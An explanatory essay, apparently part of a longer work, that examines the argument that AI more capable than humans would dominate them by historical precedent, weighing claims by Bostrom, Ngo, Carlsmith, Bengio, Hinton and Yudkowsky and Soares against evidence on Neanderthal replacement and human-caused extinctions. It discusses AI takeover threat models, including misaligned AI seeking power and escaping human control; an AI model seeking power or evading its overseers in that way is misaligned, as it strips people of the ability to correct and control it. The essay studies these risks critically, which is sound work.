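# Historical precedents for domination by more capable agents, and what they imply about AI

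## What is the argument from precedent, and who makes it?

The argument from precedent is that more capable groups have often taken over from less capable ones, so artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans could, or probably would, do the same to humans. Philosophers, computer scientists and at least one head of an AI company have made this argument, usually in a few sentences at the start of a longer one.

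Capability is how well an agent or group can achieve its aims. It covers intelligence, but also technology, organisation and numbers. Domination means that one party's decisions determine the other's fate, whether or not the other survives. Humans dominate gorillas in this sense even where gorillas are thriving, because humans could decide to change that.

### The cases

The oldest cases come from the hominins, the group of primates that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Neanderthals were the only hominins in Europe for some 350,000 years. According to *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018), they disappear from the archaeological record at about the time modern humans spread from Africa through Europe, between about 50,000 and 35,000 years ago. The two populations overlapped for long enough to meet, but the length of the overlap depends on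 how the last Neanderthal sites are dated. Some researchers put them at around 30,000 years ago, while others, in more recent work, attribute that date to contaminated samples and put the youngest sites at 41,000 or 42,000 years ago.

Other precedents come from meetings between human societies with very unequal technology. The usual examples are the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. In the textbook account that the American Historical Association summarises, Hernán Cortés led about 450 men to Mexico in 1519 and seized the Aztec emperor. Aztec forces drove him out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, but he came back with a small fleet, laid siege to the city and starved it into surrender in 1521. Francisco Pizarro and his followers toppled the Inca empire in 1532 and 1533. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, has offered both conquests as precedents for an AI takeover.

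By far the largest group concerns other animals. Humans have driven many species extinct, and many of the survivors live on human terms. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), picks tigers and gorillas because both are physically stronger than people and yet owe their survival entirely to human choices. The research group AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), puts the matter in terms of land: where humans and other animals want the same ground, the humans tend to get it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential.)

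### Gorillas, chimpanzees and a second species

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans could come to depend in the same way on a superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2015, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he made a similar comparison in reply to people who think they could always switch off a dangerous machine: "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off switch to humanity, or the Neanderthals?" His answer was that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this. He used the comparison here only to dispute the claim that the weaker party can always switch off the stronger one, and it isn't evidence about what the AI would want.

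The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this worry the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He defines it as the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are, and he leaves that question open.

A year later Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made an argument of it. In *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) he called it the second-species argument. Human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AIs will eventually become better at the same kinds of task. If they do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thought this short version plausible but too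 dependent on vague concepts, so he defended four claims in its place:

- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
- The goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want.
- The AIs would then gain control of humanity's future.

He argued that there is a "significant chance" of all this happening unless there is a concerted effort to prevent it. He doesn't mention gorillas in any of the four claims.

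Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was even more cautious about the comparison. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes building agents much more intelligent than humans as "playing with fire". He notes that some people support this view by arguing that chimpanzees would have been wise to think twice before building humans. He calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species is also limited, and it is debatable whether intelligence best explains the control humans do have. He gives more weight to the objection that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI.

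Carlsmith's own case for concern rests on six premises about what AI systems people will be able to build, which ones they will have reason to deploy, and whether some of those will seek power. The premise about seeking power relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. He assigned rough probabilities to the premises and arrived at about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. None of the six premises involves another species, yet in a 2024 essay he was still using that comparison whenever he had only two sentences to explain the risk. His short version has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and the conclusion "That's scary". He again warned that the logic was very far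 from airtight. He likes the comparison as an intuition pump, a picture that helps people feel the force of a worry before anyone has proved it.

### Neanderthals, invasive species and Aztecs

Other writers rely more on the historical record. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) writes that people last shared the Earth with other minds that talked and built technology 40,000 years ago, in ice-age Europe, and that those minds went extinct "wholly or in part due to the efforts of ours". He doesn't specify how large a part humans played. He expects superhuman AI to be a replacement species for humanity if development stays on its present path. It might treat people well or badly, he says, but the future would belong to it either way.

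Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed version of the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They are responding to the hope that humans and AIs could strike a bargain that suits both. They argue that bargains work when both sides gain enough from them or when neither can be sure of winning a fight. A predator has reason not to hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey. But predator and prey occupy different ecological niches, while companies design AI systems to occupy the human one by doing work that humans have traditionally done. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest invasive species as a better analogy. When a newcomer has large structural advantages, the native species tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives. They also point to the present mass extinction, which humans are causing unintentionally, and to human history,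 where strong imbalances of power "have generally turned out badly for the underdog". They cite biologists for the claims about species but give no source for the claim about human groups.

They add to the gorilla example that trouble comes when the two parties compete for the same place and the stronger one does not need the weaker. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once gave a similar reason for wanting people to merge with machines, saying that if two species both want to be dominant, they are going to have conflict.

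Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on AI, puts the argument as a question. Hendrycks quotes him on the poor "track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. In December 2024, Hinton asked a BBC radio audience how many examples of such control they knew of, and said there were "very few" (Common Dreams, 2025). When he asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz the same question, in an interview that *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes, Kantrowitz answered "Zero." Hinton allows one exception, a mother controlled by her baby, which he described to a conference in August 2025 as "the only model we have" (Fortune, 2025).

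Hinton's question concerns only one arrangement, in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one. Even if history held no examples of this, that would not mean the more intelligent party is always in charge, because often neither controls the other. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. The question is a challenge for anyone who plans to keep a superintelligence under human control, because that plan requires the arrangement Hinton finds so rare. It is much less useful for predicting what the superintelligence would do if the plan failed.

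Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the strongest conclusion, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), replying to critics of their own AI work, say the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. The book uses the Aztecs differently from how Bengio and colleagues use precedents. In a passage from the chapter "We'd Lose", quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would attack with technology that people did not think possible. They say this "has usually happened" when groups at different technological levels meet, and that it would be "like the Aztecs facing down guns".

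So the book's claim about frequency concerns how often the weaker side loses once a fight is on. Its reason for expecting a fight is that engineers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and the resulting systems do things nobody intended. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The Aztecs illustrate that claim, but the argument for it doesn't depend on them. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

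### The argument, premise by premise

With the gaps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. In past cases where a more capable party met a less capable one, the more capable party came to dominate.
2. It came to dominate because it was more capable.
3. AI will be more capable than humans.
4. AI is like the more capable parties of the past in the respects that mattered.
5. So people should expect AI to dominate humans, unless someone shows otherwise.

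Few people who make the argument spell out every step. AI Impacts lists its own numbered premises, but it skips premise 4 by going straight from human dominance over animals to a rule about any "species" with superior cognitive abilities.

Premise 1 is a claim about a collection of cases, so its strength depends heavily on who chose them. A reference class is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case in order to estimate its outcome. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that ended in a given outcome. If the class contains only humans and the large animals they have met, the base rate of domination looks high. If it contains every pair of species in which one is more intelligent than the other, the rate drops, because the class now includes pairs such as chimpanzees and mice, or elephants and moths, in which the more intelligent species does not dominate the other.

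To test the causal claim in premise 2, one has to judge capability by what each party had before the encounter, such as weapons, numbers and organisation. If capability is the power to bring about what one aims at, and one infers it from who won, the more capable party always wins by definition and we learn nothing from the past. Carlsmith avoids this problem by using a narrower notion. By "more intelligent" he means better at planning, learning, communicating, remembering and similar things, and explicitly not better at achieving objectives. But this narrower notion again raises doubt about whether greater capability caused the domination. AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their position more to storing and passing on information through culture than to the cognitive abilities of individuals. Carlsmith himself points out that a single human without education or help would plausibly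 do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

History can't settle whether AI will become more capable than humans, so the case for that forecast rests on other grounds. Carlsmith's reasons are largely physical. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second. Computers need not share any of these limits. The argument also depends on which capabilities count. A calculator is better at sums than any human, as AI Impacts notes, but it doesn't dominate anyone.

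Premise 4 extends the argument from the past to the future. Carlsmith's main objection is to this premise, because in none of the usual cases did the weaker party build the stronger one. He does not treat the objection as decisive. He says people will have some control over what they build, but whether they will have enough is a substantially further question.

Step 5 ends with "unless someone shows otherwise", which makes its conclusion a default presumption, meaning that one accepts it until someone gives sufficient reason against it. This shifts the burden of proof to people who expect humans to stay in control. Until they explain why, people who expect domination don't need to argue further.

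### How strong a conclusion, and about what

People who cite the same cases often draw conclusions of very different strength. The weakest conclusion is that domination is possible, and one sound case is enough to support it. Hendrycks claims only this when he writes that humans "may eventually be disempowered like animals before us". Bengio and colleagues also say only that such outcomes are "real possibilities".

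A stronger conclusion is that domination is frequent when capability is very unequal. Writers make this kind of claim when they use phrases like "usually", "generally" and "very few examples". None of these writers provides the count of cases needed to support it, which would have to include those in which a stronger party met a weaker one and little happened.

The strongest claim drawn from precedent is that more capable agents dominate less capable ones by default. A high rate of domination in past cases would not be enough to establish this for AI. One would also need a reason to group AI with rival species and conquering armies rather than with, say, powerful things that people made and kept control of.

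The outcomes vary as much as the strengths do. Neanderthals went extinct as a distinct population. Gorillas are alive but have lost control, because humans decide whether they survive. Native species lose resources when an invader leaves them less to live on. One of these outcomes can occur without the others. A people can lose most of its land and still govern itself on the remainder, and animals in a well-run reserve may be safe and well fed but have no control over what happens to them. Carlsmith treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe as separate premises. AI Impacts' version of the argument combines them in its conclusion that people will no longer steer what happens and that most of what could have been worthwhile about the future will be lost.

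It is easy to confuse losing control with going extinct. In the BBC interview, Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, then offered his question about control in support. But a species can lose control of its future and still survive, as gorillas have since losing control of theirs long ago.

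## Did modern humans displace Neanderthals and other hominins by being more capable?

Neanderthals are the closest thing in the record to a second intelligent species, so they matter more to the argument than gorillas do. They hunted large animals, made glue and ornaments, and lived much like the modern humans who replaced them. The timing suggests that modern humans contributed to their disappearance. But researchers disagree about whether modern humans were more capable, and several have built models in which Neanderthals disappear without being inferior in any way.

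### Who was alive, and when

About 100,000 years ago, at least four kinds of hominin were alive. Modern humans lived in Africa and, at times, in the Levant, on the eastern shore of the Mediterranean. Neanderthals ranged from Portugal to the Altai mountains in central Asia. The Denisovans, relatives of the Neanderthals known mostly from DNA, lived further east, and *Homo floresiensis*, a very small species, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. *Homo erectus* may still have survived in Java. By about 35,000 years ago, as far as anyone can tell, only modern humans remained.

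Modern humans did not displace Neanderthals when they first lived in the Levant. Villa and Roebroeks (2014) report in *Neandertal Demise* that modern humans lived there between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago and left burials, pigments and ornaments at Skhul and Qafzeh. The only hominin fossils from the region between 80,000 and 47,000 years ago are Neanderthal. If modern humans were really absent during that period, and their fossils are not just missing, Neanderthals either outlasted them or moved in after they had gone.

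*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) summarises recent genome comparisons indicating much earlier contact, with modern human genes entering Neanderthal populations as early as 200,000 to 250,000 years ago. The modern humans who brought those genes belonged to lineages that later died out.

Modern humans and Neanderthals met, on and off, for well over 100,000 years before one displaced the other. Anyone who credits modern humans' eventual success to capability has to explain what changed. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation gave modern humans their fully modern brain. Others think culture had built up in the meantime. It is also possible that modern humans had not changed, and the later arrivals were more numerous or luckier.

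*Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) has modern humans back in the Middle East by 55,000 years ago and overlapping with Neanderthals in Europe from about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) gives 10,000 to 15,000 years of coexistence for Europe and the Levant together. The length of the overlap matters because replacement by chance takes time, so a long overlap is easier to explain than a short one without assuming that modern humans had an advantage.

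The replacement was also uneven. According to *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020), Neanderthals survived until about 36,000 years ago in southern Iberia, which modern humans had not yet colonised, although such late dates are disputed. In northern Iberia, the radiocarbon dates discussed in *Neanderthal to Anatomically Modern Human Transition* (2023) suggest that most Neanderthal toolmaking ended before the arrival of the Aurignacian, a toolmaking tradition of the incoming modern humans. If so, those Neanderthals had few if any Aurignacian neighbours who could have displaced them.

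### Were Neanderthals less capable?

The disappearance of Neanderthals was long usually explained by their inferiority to modern humans, in intelligence or in something that depends on it. Villa and Roebroeks tested this explanation against the archaeological evidence. They collected eleven hypotheses about why Neanderthals disappeared. Nine give modern humans an advantage, such as syntactic language, better weapons, a broader diet or larger social networks, and the other two concern climate and a volcanic eruption. They then compared Neanderthal sites with those of modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Earlier writers had often made the unfair comparison of Neanderthals with later Europeans, whose art and tools date from after Neanderthals had disappeared.

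None of the eleven hypotheses had adequate archaeological support. For example, people in South Africa were fixing stone tools to handles about 70,000 years ago with a glue made of plant gum, beeswax and ochre, and some researchers argued that this took modern abstract reasoning. But Neanderthals in Europe were making pitch from birch bark 200,000 years ago, which requires heating the bark to 340–400 °C while keeping oxygen out. The claim that Neanderthals never innovated is also poorly supported. Their toolmaking traditions in western Europe lasted about 30,000 years each, but on some recent, disputed dates, the South African traditions that were supposed to have changed quickly lasted about as long.

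This does not prove that Neanderthals and modern humans were equally capable, because Villa and Roebroeks could only look for differences that leave archaeological traces. They accept, for instance, that modern humans may have brought bows and spear-throwers out of Africa, and object only that there is no solid evidence of it. Other archaeologists, including Thomas Wynn, still think the two differed enough in cognition for natural selection to act on the difference. But there is reason to discount some of the older confidence that modern humans were more capable. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* (2020) describes a double standard in which researchers presume modern humans were capable until someone proves otherwise, and presume Neanderthals were not.

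Modern humans could have displaced Neanderthals with an advantage too small to detect in stone tools. In the population model in *Living on the edge* (2019), a fall of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children drives Neanderthals extinct in under 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4 percent does so in 10,000 years. The model also counts against more dramatic explanations. If a new disease had cut infant survival by 10 percent, Neanderthals would have vanished much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Violence could explain the loss of particular groups, but Neanderthals were too thinly spread for it to explain the loss of the whole population.

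Even if we are sure that modern humans were more capable than Neanderthals, the Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore poor evidence that the gap was large.

### Models in which modern humans had an advantage

*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) presents the best-known model of this kind. It extends a standard ecological model of two species competing for the same resources, in which each species has a carrying capacity, the number of individuals its territory can support. In the extended model, carrying capacity depends on culture, and culture depends on population size. A larger population invents more, and better tools let the same land feed more people. A population can therefore settle at either of two levels, large and skilled or small and less skilled, and historical accident may determine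 which.

Wakano and colleagues extended the model to populations spreading across a landscape, and their equations make it easy to see when one side drives out the other. Neanderthal numbers, N, change at the rate

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − (N + b × H) / M)

Here r is the Neanderthals' growth rate when there is plenty of room, H is the number of modern humans, and M is the Neanderthals' carrying capacity. The term b is how much one extra modern human takes from the Neanderthals, compared with one extra Neanderthal. It would be 0 if the two groups used entirely different resources and 1 if they competed with each other as much as among themselves.

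If modern humans have filled the land at the high carrying capacity that advanced skills allow, the few remaining Neanderthals, who still have the low capacity, decline when the overlap b is greater than the low capacity divided by the high one. If advanced skills let the land feed twice as many people, this threshold is one half. Neanderthals die out if the overlap is above the threshold, but the two groups can coexist indefinitely if it is below.

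In the case that most interested Wakano and colleagues, the two species are identical, even in their ability to learn, and modern humans win only because they start with more skilled people. A small group can displace a larger one in this way if its cultural lead is big enough. Marcus Feldman, who worked on both models, said in Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that, given this result, there is no need to suppose a mutation in the modern brain. He also presumed that there was a lot of violence at the time, but that is a guess, and *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) notes that nobody has substantiated the proposals of direct confrontation between the two species.

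The model assumes that modern humans had a cultural lead. Gilpin and colleagues say that most archaeologists believe they did but a sizeable minority does not, and Villa and Roebroeks are clearly in that minority. So the model shows that a lead would have been enough to displace Neanderthals, but it provides no independent evidence of one. Wakano and colleagues also leave out interbreeding and any borrowing of skills between the species. Borrowing would presumably have narrowed the lead.

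Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, makes a stronger claim, that modern humans needed an advantage to displace Neanderthals. He simulated both populations moving across a map as the climate of the last ice age changed. In the simulations, repeated abrupt shifts in temperature and vegetation, which some researchers blame for the extinction, mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not drive the extinction as a whole. The extinction was realistic only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

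But the simulation represents "better at exploiting food" as a number, which could reflect many different traits. Timmermann's institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, mentions hunting technique, resistance to disease and fertility as possibilities. Better hunting would clearly be greater capability, but resistance to disease would count only if capability includes anything that helps a population survive.

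Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*. They combined dated sites with climate simulations to work out which environments each population could live in, and found that the two occupied similar niches. Late in the period, Neanderthals retreated southwards in south-western Europe while modern humans expanded. Banks and colleagues concluded that competition, not climate, caused the retreat.

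The case that modern humans displaced Neanderthals is partly an argument by elimination, and the Neanderthal specialist Clive Finlayson has objected to that kind of reasoning. After other researchers ruled out a volcanic eruption and then named modern humans as the cause, he called this "the default argument" in Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?* and asked for positive evidence of competition. A more recent mapping study, *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (2026), finds that the two populations' ranges overlapped but that their habitat preferences differed slightly, enough to reduce the impact of their encounters. On this evidence, competition may not have been the main cause overall, although modern humans may have played a more active part in western Europe.

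### Models in which they had none

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. Their model has two territories full of hunter-gatherer bands, with modern humans in Africa and Neanderthals in Europe (including the Levant). Neither species is better at anything. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band in the same territory takes its place. Occasionally, a band from Africa gets a chance to settle in Europe.

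Suppose Europe holds 100 bands, none with an edge over the others. The descendants of any given band then have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually holding the whole territory, so nearly every group of immigrants dies out, which looks a lot like the early dispersals into the Levant. But more modern humans keep arriving, and Neanderthals cannot come back once they are gone, so given enough time the Neanderthals always disappear.

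Kolodny and Feldman also simulated Neanderthals migrating into Africa. When Africa had the larger population, modern humans still won more often than the ratio of the two populations would suggest, because a larger population sends out more migrants and is harder for outsiders to take over.

Chance alone could be too slow to explain the replacement, because the time it takes grows roughly with the square of the number of bands. Kolodny and Feldman therefore compared their results with an overlap of 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, chance was fast enough if a typical territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so, which is a fairly undemanding condition. By the same arithmetic, an overlap of only 5,000 years would require territories to change hands about every 200 years, so anyone who accepts the shorter dates should find the model less plausible, though not impossible.

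In this model, modern humans replace Neanderthals mainly through migration, which raises the question of why modern humans kept arriving in Europe while Neanderthals did not spread into Africa. Kolodny and Feldman take this pattern from archaeology, which has found no sign of Neanderthals south of the Levant. Someone who thinks modern humans were superior could reply that a large population and a habit of expanding are themselves signs of capability, and the model can't rule this out. Kolodny and Feldman offer it as a null hypothesis, describing what would happen if neither group had an advantage, and they say that selection may also have played a part. The model does show that replacement alone is not evidence of an advantage.

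*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) modelled Neanderthal extinction without competition from modern humans. Neanderthals were already few, so the paper examined three dangers that conservation biologists associate with small populations. Inbreeding makes individuals less healthy. Allee effects lower the birth rate because people struggle to find mates. Chance variation in births, deaths or the ratio of the sexes can wipe out a small group. The paper concluded that these dangers might have been enough to cause extinction, even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans in their cognitive, social and cultural traits.

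There is some physical evidence that Neanderthal populations were small and inbred. Their genomes have low diversity, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón* (2019) reports signs of inbreeding in skeletons from a Spanish cave. Small numbers explain why Neanderthals were vulnerable, but not why they disappeared when they did. They had lived in small numbers for a very long time, and Wakano and colleagues note that they repeatedly recovered from bad climates and may, at least in Germany, have been most numerous just before modern humans arrived. Small population size is also not independent of the other proposed causes, because a harsh climate or nearby competitors can keep a population small.

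### Absorption

In 2004, *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* argued that the two populations had hardly interbred. A draft Neanderthal genome overturned this in 2010. Villa and Roebroeks put the Neanderthal share of DNA in people outside Africa at 1.5 to 2.1 percent. They think interbreeding and assimilation, helped by low Neanderthal numbers, explain much of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

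Amadei and colleagues modeled whether interbreeding could account for nearly all of the Neanderthals' replacement. In their model, small Neanderthal groups stay at a constant size and repeatedly take in a few modern humans from a much larger population. Everyone has the same chances of surviving and reproducing, whatever their ancestry. Each round of immigration slightly dilutes the Neanderthal genes. For example, if newcomers made up one in a hundred of the breeding adults in each generation, the Neanderthal share would fall below 5 percent after about 300 generations, or some 7,500 years. Their model produces almost complete replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

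That range is a problem if the two populations overlapped in Europe for only about 5,000 years, but it fits better if the earlier contacts in the Levant are included. The model also treats the modern human population as infinitely large. The justification is that estimates put Neanderthals at only a few thousand, one or two orders of magnitude fewer than modern humans.

In an older model, Neanderthals also disappeared, but partly because they were good at adapting. In Arizona State University's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change*, the archaeologist Michael Barton explains that Neanderthals coped with severe conditions by changing their behaviour, and that this success exposed them to absorption by more numerous modern humans.

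Whether absorption counts as extinction depends on what one wanted to survive. The Neanderthal body type and any separate Neanderthal society are gone. But if Neanderthals were absorbed, many of them would have living descendants, and the population could have disappeared without anyone dying early. Villa and Roebroeks say that, in this sense, Neanderthals did not go extinct. Still, 2 percent of a genome is very little of a people to survive.

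Absorption through interbreeding is a form of displacement, in that one population took over another's territory. It isn't obviously domination, because a population may be diluted over 10,000 years without either side deciding on it, and perhaps without anyone noticing at the time. Absorption has no direct counterpart in AI, because machines can't interbreed with people, whatever comes of proposals to merge with them.

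Villa and Roebroeks compare the Neanderthals with the hunter-gatherers whom farmers displaced in Europe from about 7,500 years ago. The two groups lived alongside each other for thousands of years in the north-west, and 16 percent of maternal lineages in Central Europe today come from the hunter-gatherers. Nobody attributes the displacement to farmers being more intelligent. The comparison is a good argument that displacement doesn't require greater intelligence, but a weaker one against greater capability in general, because farming is a technology that let the newcomers feed far more people from the same land.

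### What specialists think

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 people, mostly researchers in the field, to rate from 0 to 6 how much each possible cause contributed to the disappearance of Neanderthals. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competitive advantages of modern humans 2.40. Population size scored highest of any single cause, at 4.44. Social advantages scored 3.19 and technological ones 2.60, while cognitive advantages scored 2.19, ahead only of differences in physique.

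Specialists' answers about competition varied more than their answers about demography, and Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the field is deeply divided over competition, so these numbers don't show that specialists have rejected it. They also found no meaningful link between people's views on social hierarchy and their views on Neanderthals, so the disagreement seems to be scientific.

The survey is limited evidence of what happened. Only about 29 percent of the researchers invited by email replied, and other respondents came through Twitter. Just two respondents wrote in absorption as a cause, but that probably reflects its absence from the questionnaire's list more than opinion in the field. The survey also dates from 2020, though newer work has not produced agreement. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, a 2025 preprint, still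 describes the roles of climate and modern humans as unresolved.

### Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and the rest

The other hominins add little evidence on whether greater capability led to displacement. Denisovans interbred with modern humans and left genes in some people alive today, so absorption may partly explain their disappearance too. But so few fossils exist that nobody can say with confidence when the last Denisovans lived, let alone why they disappeared. Kolodny and Feldman leave them out of their analysis for lack of data.

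*Homo floresiensis* disappeared at roughly the time modern humans were spreading through the islands of South-East Asia. The timing suggests that modern humans may have displaced them, but there is no good evidence that the two met on Flores. A small island population can also die out for many reasons unrelated to a rival.

Reconstructions of past climate suggest that *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals each lost a significant part of the range of climates they could live in just before they went extinct. On this account, climate change was the main cause of all three extinctions, and competition with modern humans probably made matters worse for the Neanderthals. This account conflicts with Timmermann's simulations, at least on the Neanderthals. Modern humans are much harder to blame for the extinction of the older species, since *Homo heidelbergensis* died out long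 before modern humans spread across Eurasia.

### How many cases can capability claim?

Modern humans could plausibly have caused the disappearance of three other hominins: Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*. Only the Neanderthals left enough evidence to test the idea.

The arrival of modern humans probably contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, because Neanderthals had survived several hundred thousand years of changing climate and then vanished within a few thousand years of modern humans' spread. Modern humans plausibly had some advantage in culture or in getting food, though models without one also fit if the two groups overlapped for long enough. The claim that modern humans won by being more intelligent is the weakest of these three claims, because the archaeology does not show it and the models that give modern humans an advantage do not depend on it.

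Modern humans as a whole probably outnumbered Neanderthals, and it is reasonable to count numbers as part of capability when comparing whole populations. Doing so makes the case look more secure, but the precedent is then that a large population absorbed or replaced a small one, which would hold even if the two were equally intelligent. The hominin evidence that more capable parties dominate because they are more capable consists of one probable displacement with several competing explanations, and two disappearances that nobody can yet explain.

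## What do human-caused extinctions show about the fate of less capable species?

Animals provide far more cases than the hominins do, and there is little doubt that humans were more capable than they were. Since modern humans spread out of Africa, they have probably helped to drive well over a thousand species extinct. But the losses were very uneven. Australia lost nearly all of its large animals, while Africa kept most of them, and almost no small mammals on the continents died out. Humans were more capable in all of these places, so something else must explain why some species died out and others didn't.

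### Which large animals disappeared, and when

Until about 50,000 years ago, elephants or their relatives lived on every continent except Australia and Antarctica. The Americas also had sabre-toothed cats and giant ground sloths, and Australia had giant relatives of the wombat. Researchers call such animals megafauna, a term that usually covers anything above about 44 kilograms. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) count 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 of which survived to the year 1000.

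In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014), Sandom, Faurby and colleagues searched the literature and found 177 mammal species of at least 10 kilograms that disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The continental figures in the table add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from several continents.

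The shares lost are only roughly comparable because some sources count species and others count genera (groups of closely related species). *Large-scale mitogenomic analysis of the phylogeography of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* gives the figures for Eurasian genera and the lower figure for North America. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) puts the North American loss at about 80 percent.

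| Continent | Large mammal species lost | Share lost | Arrival of modern humans | Main period of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australasia | 26 | In Australia, every land species of 50 kg or more | 72,000–44,000 years ago | 60,000–40,000 years ago |
| North America | 43 | 72–80% of large genera | By about 13,400 years ago, perhaps well before | From 20,000–15,000 years ago, with some survivors until 7,000–5,000 |
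| South America | 62 | Up to 78% of species (Uruguay) | About 15,000 years ago | As in North America |
| Europe | 19 | About 36% of large genera in Eurasia as a whole | About 45,000 years ago, long after other hominins | Scattered between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago |
| Asia | 38 | See Europe | Varied, long after other hominins in the south | Scattered, as in Europe |
| Africa | 18 | At most 13% of species in any country south of the Sahara | Evolved there | Spread over a long period |

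Australia, the Americas and most large islands lost their large animals in much the same order that modern humans reached them. Australia lost its large animals tens of thousands of years before the Americas did, and most large islands lost theirs later still. Madagascar's giant animals survived until about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand's until about 600 years ago.

### The case for humans

Sandom and colleagues tested whether human history or climate better explained the severity of the losses. They divided the continents into 229 countries and parts of countries, and sorted these into three groups by their hominin history. The first group was sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins evolved. The second was most of Eurasia, where earlier hominins had lived in or near each area before modern humans came. The third was Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first hominins. For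 climate, they measured how much temperature and rainfall had changed since the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and how fast animals would have had to move to stay in suitable conditions.

A model using only human history accounted for 64 percent of the variation in losses of large species, while the best model using only climate accounted for 20 percent. When a model included both, temperature mattered only in Eurasia. Sub-Saharan Africa and southern South America had similar climate changes but nearly opposite outcomes. California's climate was fairly stable, but it lost 21 large species, 53 percent of its total.

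These 229 regions are not independent, because modern humans entered the Americas and Australia only a few times and neighbouring regions shared most of their animals. Sandom and colleagues corrected for the similarity between neighbours, and the link between humans and extinctions remained. But any other lasting difference between Africa and the Americas could produce a similar pattern, so showing that humans caused the extinctions also requires evidence about timing.

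Svenning and colleagues first point out that large animals had already survived many ice ages, some of them colder than the last. Relatives of the elephant had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before disappearing from both. Earlier climate changes caused extinctions among trees and molluscs as well as large animals, whereas the recent losses were overwhelmingly of large animals.

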